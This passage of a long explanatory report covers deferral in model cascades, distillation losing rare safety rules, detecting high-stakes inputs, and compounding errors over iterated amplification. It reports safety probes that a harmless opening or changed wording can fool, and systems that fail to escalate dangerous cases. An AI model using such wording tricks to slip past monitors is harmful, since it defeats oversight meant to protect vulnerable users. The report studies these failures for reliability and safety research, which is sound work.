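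The total loss jumps whenever the student switches from answering to deferring, so it is impractical to minimise directly. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more answer and extended the usual cross-entropy loss to cover it. If training could choose from all possible functions, minimising their surrogate would also minimise the total loss.

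Real students come from a restricted class, such as networks of a certain size. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that the 2020 surrogate loss can fail here, because minimising it might not find a student that achieves a perfect result together with the expert, even if the class contains one. They construct losses that do find a perfect solution, if one exists, when there are several experts to choose from, both for joint training and for a fixed student. Since a small student may have no perfect solution, they also prove bounds that don't assume one exists, but these contain a gap that need not disappear when the student's capacity is limited.

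Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so Soen and colleagues leave the student unchanged and train only the deferral rule. They define one hypothetical distribution of inputs that favours the student and another that favours the expert, and the rule defers any input that fits the expert's distribution better. Engineers can then change the deferral rate without retraining the rule. In their experiments, the method was competitive with earlier ones and more robust to different kinds of corrupted data.

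### How well deferral tracks errors

Zellinger and Thomson's cascade error theorem explains why Llama 3.1 405B was so useful. Its baseline is the error rate from deferring inputs at random. The actual rate is lower if the cascade tends to defer inputs that the student would get wrong, and higher if it tends to defer inputs that the stronger system gets wrong.

Suppose the student errs on 10% of inputs and the stronger system errs on 2%, regardless of which inputs it receives. If the student defers a random 20% of inputs, the combined error rate is 8.4%. If the deferred inputs include all of the student's errors, the rate falls to 0.4%. If they include none of them, it rises to 10.4%, which is worse than never deferring.

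In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested this with small, fast models that choose actions in the shooting game Doom. Each model answered 600 questions about what to do next and passed the 30% it was least confident about to Qwen3.6, a slower model that reasons before answering and scored 69% on its own. Bailo measured how informative each model's confidence was with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

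| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The least accurate of these models gained the most from deferral, and the most accurate gained almost nothing. Across nine models, each tested with the options in two orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87. Bailo chose the model and deferral rate on some games and measured the gain on others. The gain was 13 points with the options in their usual order and 8 points with them shuffled. Combining the models did not reliably beat Qwen3.6 alone, so the main benefit was similar accuracy with far fewer calls to the slow model.

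The base version of Laya was usually right about fights and doors and usually wrong about when to leave, and its confidence reflected those differences. Within a single type of situation, though, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). A prescription checker with the same weakness would hand over the kinds of prescription it generally handles badly, but would probably fail to hand over the one dangerous dose among thousands of routine ones.

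Bailo also let the models play in real time. No version reached the exit in 33 games, and the versions that followed Qwen3.6's plans for longest were typically using plans based on a view of the game 9 to 29 seconds old. The decision to defer therefore has to account for the harm that can happen while the student waits.

### When more deferral makes things worse

Deferral lowers accuracy when the second system is worse than the first on the inputs it receives. One of Bailo's models, trained specifically for Doom, was 86% accurate alone and 84% accurate after it deferred 30% of its decisions to Qwen3.6.

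*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in models that check text for false or inconsistent statements. The researchers reversed the usual order of a cascade, so that the strongest of three cheap models judged each item first and the items on which its confidence was lowest went to weaker models. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty texts and on sound ones. They used GPT-6 Sol, a much more expensive model, for comparison.

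| Type of fault | Strongest cheap model | Best cascade | Share it passed on | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 30% | 81.6% |
| Invents facts | 82.7% | 84.6% | 20% | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with its source | 82.7% | 84.6% | 20% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Breaks its instructions | 71.1% | 71.8% | 10% | 78.9% |

For the first three faults, accuracy peaked when the strongest model handed 20% to 30% of items to a weaker model, and fell when it handed over more. A weaker model can improve on the verdicts the strongest model is least sure of, but the strongest model is more often right when it is more confident. For texts that contradict themselves, every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy, and the models' mistakes also overlapped most on that fault.

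The gains for the first three faults remained when Liu and colleagues chose the deferral rates on separate data, but the cascade's lead over GPT-6 Sol was then too small to be statistically significant. They sent the items to weaker models, so the experiment doesn't show that deferring to a stronger system has a similar peak.

A stronger system adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the student. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that large language models repeated the confident errors of Jev, a cheap decision model, in 96% of their verdicts. The guide also says that a cascade won't help if the fast model is less than 60% accurate, but Bailo's most successful model scored 56%. Cascades can still save money when models share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), they matched the best expensive judge for less than half its cost on seven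 of nine sets of tests. On another set, the best cascade sent 98.5% of the comparisons to the expensive judge and only matched its performance.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that distilled students copy their teachers' mistakes disproportionately, so a student's teacher may not catch its errors. If a student approves a drug dose because it lost a warning about the kidneys in distillation, deferring to the teacher can restore that warning, but it can't help if the teacher would approve the dose too.

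### Learning from the answers that come back

In an ordinary cascade, the student learns nothing from the inputs it passes on, so it may defer the same kind of question thousands of times. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) adds a memory to the cascade. Whenever the strong model answers a deferred question, it also writes a strategy, which contains the question, the answer and general advice for similar problems. When a new question arrives, the system finds the two most similar stored questions and adds their strategies to the weak model's prompt, without changing the weak model's parameters.

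The weak model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the strong model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which were old by 2026. The table compares this system with an ordinary cascade.

| Test | Questions passed on, ordinary → with memory | Overall accuracy, ordinary → with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (maths) | 59.4% → 30.8% | 66.0% → 70.4% |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 46.3% → 32.4% | 52.8% → 58.3% |
| MetaMath (maths) | 49.3% → 23.7% | 65.2% → 71.6% |
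| NASA history | 26.7% → 22.5% | 71.9% → 72.6% |

On GSM-Symbolic, the weak model's own accuracy rose from 15% to 48%. The maths tests contain many variations on the same problems, so the model can reuse an old strategy. The gains were much smaller on the history questions, which don't repeat in this way.

When Wu and colleagues stored only questions and answers, without the general advice, the weak model's accuracy on the history test fell to 28% and it handed 65% of the questions to the strong model. The memory can contain wrong strategies, because the system accepts any strategy the strong model is confident enough about.

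A memory of this kind lets a student use a rule that doesn't fit in its parameters, but the system has to find the rule when it applies. The system could miss a drug warning for a new patient with weak kidneys if that patient looks more like the thousands of healthy patients who take the drug than like the earlier kidney patient whose case produced the warning.

Engineers can also use deferred answers for further training. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* describes a system by Guo and colleagues that uses escalation failures to improve its cheaper models, then retrains the router to match their new abilities. Without retraining, the router would keep escalating questions that the cheaper models had learned to answer.

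Such training could make rare cases much more common in the training data. Suppose kidney patients make up one input in 10,000, and the student defers one input in 1,000, including every kidney patient. Kidney patients then make up a tenth of the deferred answers, a thousand times their usual share. The rare safety rule in the earlier storage example needed only 50 times its usual weight to stay above the cut-off. But if the student confidently approves the dangerous doses instead of deferring them, no kidney patients enter the new training data.

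## Whether a limited student can recognise the inputs it should hand over

A student that has lost the link between weak kidneys and a particular drug will approve a dangerous dose and see no reason to hand the prescription over. Deferral can make up for missing knowledge only if the student, or a component that runs beside it, can still detect that the input needs a stronger system. Engineers can check whether the student is uncertain, the input is unfamiliar, or the stakes are high. These signs often occur together, but each can occur alone.

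### Uncertain, unfamiliar and high-stakes inputs

An input is uncertain if the student spreads probability over several answers. It is unfamiliar if it differs greatly from everything in the transfer set. It is high-stakes if one bad answer would do serious harm, even if the student is confident and the input looks ordinary.

| Prescription | Uncertain? | Unfamiliar? | High-stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
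| A mild skin cream that doctors prescribe once or twice a day equally often | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary vitamin tablets, on a foreign form with an unusual layout | No | Yes | No |
| A standard dose of a common drug that builds up in weak kidneys, for a patient who has them | No | No | Yes |

A confidence threshold would hand over the skin cream prescription, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would hand over the vitamin prescription. Both would miss the kidney patient's prescription, the only one of the three where deferral would prevent much harm.

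Even a perfectly calibrated student can fail to recognise the inputs it should hand over. Suppose one in 10,000 people who take a drug has weak kidneys, which makes the standard dose dangerous, and the student can't distinguish these patients from the rest. It approves the standard dose for everybody and is right 99.99% of the time. If it is perfectly calibrated, it reports 99.99% confidence on every prescription, including the dangerous one. A confidence threshold would therefore make it hand over either all the prescriptions or none, depending on whether the threshold is above or below 99.99%.

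Real students are also often badly calibrated, partly because distillation can damage calibration. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models of the time misjudged their own competence in over a fifth of cases.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also miss cases that the student should hand over. Many measure how far an input lies from the nearest training example. The record of a patient with weak kidneys may differ from a healthy patient's in only one blood-test result out of hundreds of entries, so the distance is small. Engineers could give that result more weight, but only if they already knew it mattered.

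### Recognising danger without knowing what to do

The optimistic view is that recognising a danger takes much less knowledge than dealing with it. A receptionist who meets a visitor with chest pain and a numb arm can call a doctor without knowing how to treat a heart attack. A student model could likewise hand over every case involving weak kidneys.

A broad rule like this also justifies using more of the student's limited capacity. At the earlier cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats saved per bit, a rule about one drug that applies to one input in a million and saves 10 nats each time is worth at most 20 bits of capacity. A rule to hand over all kidney patients applies to one input in 10,000, so it is worth up to 2,000 bits if engineers design the loss to save 10 nats for each correct handover too.

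The student also does little harm if it hands over a safe prescription, because the amplified system approves it and the hospital loses only some time and money.

Experimental evidence supports this view. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise text about situations where serious harm is possible. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using examples from GPT-4o, and tested them on six other collections of text, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes texts with an average AUROC above 0.91, where 0.5 would be chance.

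The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the same text, using roughly a millionth of the computation because they reuse activations that the model produces anyway. They also worked on smaller models, including one with 8 billion parameters. As few as 32 labelled examples from a probe's intended setting improved it considerably. But these tests were easier than real use, because half of the texts were high-stakes and McKenzie and colleagues left out texts that GPT-4o had rated as borderline.

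### Stakes that only an expert can see

The pessimistic view is that recognising some high-stakes inputs requires understanding the answer. Almost anyone would find chest pain alarming, but a standard dose alongside a slightly abnormal blood test is alarming only to someone who knows that the kidneys clear the drug, and a student may have lost that fact in distillation.

The probes' mistakes suggest that the probes rely partly on alarming words. One probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its classification changed when McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". Humour or a harmless opening sometimes lowered a dangerous request's score, as in a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street. A student with such a probe might hand over a frightened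 patient's question about vitamins but handle a calmly worded, potentially fatal prescription itself.

A medical test found a similar divide between obvious and hidden danger. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, wrote 60 patient scenarios and had ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, judge how urgently each patient needed care. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, the system recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. It did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

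DHInsights (2026) reports that the system also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, so these misses were not a trade-off for fewer false alarms. In one scenario, the system described the danger of early respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. The test concerned advice to patients rather than deferral between models, but both involve deciding whether to hand a case over, and a system can get that decision wrong even after recognising the danger. Engineers therefore have to test whether a student hands an input over, as well as whether it can describe the risk.

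### What a good recogniser still misses

High-stakes inputs can be very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Suppose one input in 10,000 is high-stakes, and a student hands over 95% of these inputs and 1% of all the others. A million inputs include 100 high-stakes ones, of which the student hands over 95 and misses 5. It also hands over 9,999 inputs that are not high-stakes. It therefore hands over about 1% of all inputs, and fewer than one in 100 of those is high-stakes. At 100 million inputs a day, it misses 500 high-stakes ones.

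A 95% catch rate is a generous assumption. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed 1% false alarms, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. The table applies those rates to the same traffic.

| Recogniser, with 1% false alarms | High-stakes inputs caught | Missed per million inputs | Missed per day at 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
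| The example above | 95% | 5 | 500 |
| Best language model | 55% | 45 | 4,500 |
| Best probe | 43% | 57 | 5,700 |

Engineers can catch more of the inputs the student should hand over if they accept more false alarms, and the probes did much better at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%. But at the earlier cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, deferring 20% of inputs raises the average cost per input to about 200 times that of running the student alone.

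A medium-sized model could check the flagged inputs first, but it might discard some that should be handed over, and it can't recover inputs that the probe never flagged. In McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage system, a language model reads only the texts with middling probe scores. This combination worked better than either method alone with all but the strongest language model. However, the language model never reads a dangerous text if its probe score is very low.

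The harm from the 500 high-stakes inputs the student fails to hand over each day depends on why it missed them. If it answers 90% of them correctly, it gets 50 wrong. But a student that has lost the fact that makes an input dangerous is likely both to keep the input and to answer it badly, and in the worst case it gets all 500 wrong. An evaluator who multiplies the student's miss rate by its error rate on all high-stakes inputs could therefore underestimate the harm tenfold.

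Random checks would rarely find the high-stakes inputs that the student failed to hand over. If the amplified system re-examined 10,000 random inputs from those the student had kept, it would have about a 5% chance of finding even one.

### Deferral on altered inputs

A small model's method for recognising which inputs to hand over may stop working if the inputs change after engineers set its threshold. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a cascade of two image classifiers trained on clean photographs. The small model passed a photograph to the large one whenever its confidence was below 70%. The researchers then added noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage.

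On clean photographs from 10 categories, the cascade was 92.2% accurate. With noise, its accuracy fell to between 38% and 58%, depending on the severity. Deferral could still have helped, because under the mildest noise the large model was 84% accurate and the small one 67%. But the small model's confidence had become a poor indicator of which photographs to defer. On a scale where random deferral scores 0 and ideal deferral scores 1, the cascade's score fell from 0.69 to about 0.35. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this lowered accuracy by 19 points. The size of the loss is uncertain because the figures don't fit together well. Even random deferral between those two models should give an accuracy between 67% and 84%, which is higher than the cascade's accuracy with noise.

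On photographs from 100 categories, severe noise brought both models below 10% accuracy, and no deferral rule could have rescued the cascade.

Gradual damage caused a failure that was harder to notice. When the damage to the 10-category photographs built up over 30 frames, the small model made more mistakes but passed on only 34% to 39% of the photographs, down from 50.5%. The cascade's accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, so an engineer who monitored only their stability would have thought that the cascade had improved.

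A prescription checker could have the same problem if a laboratory's kidney test slowly drifted out of calibration. These classifiers are tiny by modern standards, and engineers could adjust the threshold as conditions change. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a falling deferral rate as evidence that its student is improving.

### When asking for help is provably safe

Learning theorists have worked out when a learner can avoid serious mistakes by asking for the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that either answers or says "I don't know" and is then shown the right answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, and it must say "I don't know" fewer than a fixed number of times, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

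One of their examples is a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either is. With 10 regular customers, there are 90 possible pairs. The owner makes a prediction only when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome, and otherwise says "I don't know" and watches what happens. Every such evening rules out at least one pair, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times and never makes a wrong prediction.

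This much caution can make a learner say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a warning applies only when every condition on an unknown list is met, and the list could include any of 40 yes-or-no facts about the patient. A learner that is free to guess can find the list after at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" about a million times, since the number grows in proportion to 2^(*n*/2) for *n* facts. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study learners that may make some mistakes in order to say "I don't know" less often.

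The guarantee of accuracy also depends on the true rule being among those the learner considers. If a student can't represent an exception for weak kidneys, all the rules it can represent may approve the standard dose for a patient who has them. Because the rules agree, the student wrongly approves the dose instead of asking.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, applies the same principle to imitating a teacher whose choices are partly random. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the teacher with the remaining probability. Suppose one model assigns the teacher a probability of 0.9 of approving a dose and 0.1 of warning against it, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator then approves with probability 0.2, warns with probability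 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. As answers come in, the plausible models become more alike and the imitator asks less.

In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients, who would leave once the recommendations were clearly wrong for them. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the teacher an average of about 487 times per run and never lost a client. The true teacher was one of roughly half a million models it considered.

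Engineers have to choose a cut-off, α, that sets how implausible a model must become before the imitator ignores it. If the imitator initially gives the true model weight *w*, the chance that it ever ignores that model is at most α/*w*. The proven limit on the imitator's queries grows in proportion to 1/α³, so reducing α tenfold makes the bound on that mistake ten times smaller but raises the limit on queries a thousandfold.

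*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers mistakes that nobody can repair. It first shows that, in the worst case, if the share of inputs on which a learner asks its mentor shrinks towards zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The inputs may fall into so many separate regions that asking about one teaches the learner nothing about the others. It then has to guess in most regions, and the small risks add up.

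Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner can do better if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and whatever the mentor does on one input must be almost as safe on similar inputs. The learner mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. Before it takes an action, it finds the most similar earlier input on which the mentor took that action, and asks the mentor for help if that input is too different from the current one. As the number of steps grows, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of inputs on which it asks for help both approach zero.

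The risk may fall very slowly, though. If *n* numbers describe each input, the proven limit on the extra risk after *T* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)). With only ten numbers, halving that limit takes about two million times as many steps. The condition about similar inputs is also doubtful for a limited student. If the student has dropped the feature for weak kidneys, its internal representation may place patients with weak kidneys right beside healthy ones, for whom the mentor approved the standard dose.

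Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, takes a more practical approach that doesn't require engineers to define stakes. A compact model keeps an input if its decision matches the larger model's prediction, and otherwise passes it to the larger model. But to predict a mismatch without running the larger model every time, engineers need examples of mismatches, and a rare exception provides very few.

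### Routing and consultation in deployed products

Companies already use both routing and consultation between models, though the stronger model isn't necessarily the weaker one's teacher. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that a router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

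Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "strong reactions" from users. He explained in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the system routes each message separately and switches models only temporarily. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch. Besides wasting computing power, false alarms may therefore cause resentment by changing the model in the middle of a personal conversation.

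A router that assesses one message at a time can also miss stakes that depend on earlier context. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs, because a later conversation may look harmless without them.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free and Go plans to reasoning models in December 2025. Storyboard18 noted that this removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered its fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, good enough to handle them. Targeted training can help a great deal once a company has identified a rare kind of input. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 raised its score on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations from 27% to 92%.

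Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a system in which a smaller model, Sonnet or Haiku, carries out a task and decides when to consult the larger model Opus. Opus reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or a correction, and the smaller model continues. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. On a test of fixing software, Sonnet with the advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task.

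A smaller model doesn't always ask for help when it should. Anthropic's product documentation, *Advisor tool*, warns that without extra instructions, models tend to consult the advisor too rarely in some areas, particularly coding. A two-sentence reminder, given if Haiku 4.5 had not asked by its second turn, raised the share of tasks it completed by about 7 percentage points, so Haiku had been missing out on useful help. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and made Opus slightly worse. These are average scores on ordinary tasks, so they can't show whether Haiku would ask about a rare and dangerous one.

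For coding, Anthropic also suggests requiring the model to consult the advisor before it first changes a file, even by one line. The documentation calls this rule "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". Instructions much like the suggested ones, including such a rule, raised Haiku's pass rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on questions that required web browsing by about 4 points.

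A rule of this kind suits a limited student because it depends on what the student is about to do, which is easy to detect, so the student doesn't have to understand the danger. Always deferring on drugs with a narrow safety margin works the same way, but somebody still has to list the right drugs, and the hospital pays for many unnecessary checks.

The hospital would also have to decide what happens when the stronger system is unavailable. In Anthropic's product, if a call to the advisor fails, the smaller model continues without advice. That is reasonable for most coding tasks, but a prescription checker should withhold approval until the stronger system or a doctor has reviewed the prescription.

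## What happens to the losses over repeated rounds

In iterated amplification, a student that has dropped the kidney warning becomes part of the next teacher. That teacher might put the warning back, or the warning might stay lost while the next student loses something else.

### What search restores in Go

AlphaGo Zero is a hopeful example. A Go program can try to win but play badly, or it can play skilfully towards positions that it wrongly rates as good, which is a little like having the wrong goal. If the network overrates a losing position, search steers the program towards it, but search also examines positions several moves further on, which exposes the problem and lowers the rating. Search therefore improves both the program's skill and its choice of positions to aim for, while distillation makes both somewhat worse.

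The raw network ended up over 2,000 Elo points below its teacher, but the program kept improving because each round of search added more strength than distillation had removed. On this view, distillation doesn't have to preserve alignment perfectly, as long as the next round of amplification can restore what was lost.

But the network also trains on who won each game, so it eventually learns to rate an overrated position lower, even if search overrates it too. There is no such result to show whether a summary kept a doctor properly informed. The person in the amplified system has to judge that, with help from copies of the model that may have the same fault. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-generated training data, notes that reinforcement learning on such data can restore normal improvement when a verification signal is available, but iterated amplification usually has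 no such signal.

### How failures multiply

In March 2017, Christiano warned that the chance of failure could grow exponentially over the rounds. Suppose one reply in a billion is bad, the person relies on 1,000 replies to produce each answer, and a single bad reply spoils the answer. The team then fails once in a million answers. If the next student copies the team faithfully, the next team fails once in a thousand answers, and the one after that fails 63% of the time.

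He had already proposed a fix, called reliability amplification, in October 2016. Three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most popular. If only one copy is bad, the other two can usually defeat it, provided they recognise good proposals better than chance.

Engineers have long protected computations, which have one right answer, by running them three times and taking the majority answer. Voting works less well when a question has many good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of a model picks at random. If good copies can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the error below 1%. In a long task the copies also need a shared plan, so that the others can take over if one fails. A bad copy that is much smarter than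 the rest may still win the vote. The copies also spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task, so the method gives up some capability for reliability. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that amplification would more than make up for this.

### A model of voting and distillation

In the simplest case, each question has two possible answers and the copies make independent errors. If each is wrong with probability *e*, a vote of three goes wrong when exactly two are wrong, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or when all three are, which has probability *e*³. Distillation then adds new errors at a rate *d*, so the next student's error rate is

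*e*′ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³ + *d*.

The table shows where the error settles if the first teacher makes no mistakes.

| Errors added by each distillation | Where the student's error settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 6.1% |
| 9% | 15.3% |
| 10% | Nowhere; it passes 50% in round 35 |

When *d* is 1%, nearly all of the error comes from the latest distillation, because voting has removed almost all the errors from earlier rounds. Even a first student with an error rate of 40% would end up at 1.03%. Once *d* exceeds about 9.6%, though, the error no longer settles at a low rate. With *d* at 10%, it is 19.5% after ten rounds and 23.5% after twenty, which an engineer could easily mistake for levelling off, but by round 38 every answer is wrong.

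This model leaves out the multiplication that worried Christiano. If an answer depends on *k* replies, each decided by a vote, the team's error is about 3*ke*² when errors are small. A low resting point then exists only if *d* is at most about 1/(12*k*), which is 0.8% for ten replies and 0.008% for 1,000.

Distillation may remove some errors as well as add them. Richard Möhn introduced overseer failures into a tiny version of Christiano and colleagues' system. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Möhn reports that the student learned to be more reliable than the amplified system that trained it. This may be because scattered failures follow no pattern, which makes them harder to learn than the right answers. Möhn warns that the experiment yielded few other insights.

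### Copies with the same gap

Copies of one student don't make independent errors. If the student has lost the kidney warning, all three copies vote to approve the dangerous dose. A 1% error rate could mean that the student has a 1% chance of failing on every input, which voting cuts to 0.03%, or that it always fails on 1% of inputs, which voting doesn't reduce. If each round of distillation adds another 0.1% of inputs on which the student always fails, and nothing restores what was lost, the total reaches 5% after 50 rounds.

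Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error copies share. They asked 15 open models to estimate quantities, in teams of up to 30 copies. Combining 30 answers typically gave an error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's. If the copies' errors had been unbiased as well as independent, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies answered independently, but on each question their answers were scattered around the same wrong value.

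If ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors across questions, *N* copies are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The typical ρ was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams and left the shared error almost unchanged.

Voting works when attempts go wrong in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school maths problems. On most hard science problems, however, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting makes small models less accurate, because more samples reinforce a wrong answer the model already favours. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about videos, compared with 78.5 for a single ordinary call.

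Longer reasoning may even make agreement more misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

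The team could check answers instead of voting on them. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that an independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the checker's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its rate for wrong ones. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 19, which raises a student's accuracy from 90% to 99.4%. But if the checker is a copy that has lost the kidney warning, it accepts a dangerous dose as readily as a safe one, so for patients who need that warning the factor is 1 and the odds don't improve.

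A gap therefore closes only if the next teacher has another source for what the student lost. If the person remembers to ask about kidneys in every round, the teacher always gives the warning, even if each student drops it again. The loss then persists without growing. If the person relied on the previous student for the warning, the new teacher lacks it too, and the next student can't learn it from that teacher's answers.

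### Training on the output of earlier models

Research on "model collapse" examines what happens when each model learns from its predecessor's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that models first lose the rare events in the tails of the original distribution. Sampling alone can cause this. If a warning appears in one output in 10,000 and engineers sample 10,000 outputs, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no warnings. A successor trained only on that sample would have no examples of the warning to learn from.

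Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: sampling, imperfect training, and a model's limited ability to represent the data. They argue that the third, on its own, causes a loss only in the first generation, because a second student of the same design could copy the first exactly. That is mildly reassuring about capacity, but iterated amplification also gives each student new skills to learn. If the student's size stays the same, those skills can displace rare rules that earlier students had kept.

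"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes a main experiment in which each generation of a 125-million-parameter language model was fine-tuned on text from the previous one, starting with Wikipedia articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

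Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on deleting all earlier data after each round, which developers of large models don't do. They still take the loss of rare data seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that adding to the real data, rather than replacing it, can reduce the damage.

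It is less clear how much fresh data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares are not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, derived how quickly old errors fade in a common kind of image generator. If a share α of each round's data is fresh, and the error added in each round is small, the contribution of an error made *m* rounds ago shrinks by a factor of about

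(1 − α)^(2*m*).

If every round adds the same error, the total levels off at roughly 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that amount, where α is the fraction of the data that is fresh. The multiple is 1.3 when half the data is fresh, 5.3 when a tenth is, and 50 when a hundredth is. Fresh data keeps the total from growing without limit but can't bring it to zero. These totals are averages over the whole distribution, so they don't guarantee that any particular rare case survives.

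In iterated amplification, the person's own decisions are the closest thing to fresh data. They may be a small share of the training data, since in Christiano and colleagues' experiments a model that predicts the person's decisions generated most of it. A person who never meets a kidney patient also adds no fresh data about such patients.

Repeated distillation may preserve general rules better than exceptions. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of simple networks can settle on a structured dataset instead of steadily degrading. After many rounds, a model might keep a broad habit of caution but lose an arbitrary fact about one drug.

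### Whether dispositions fade or grow

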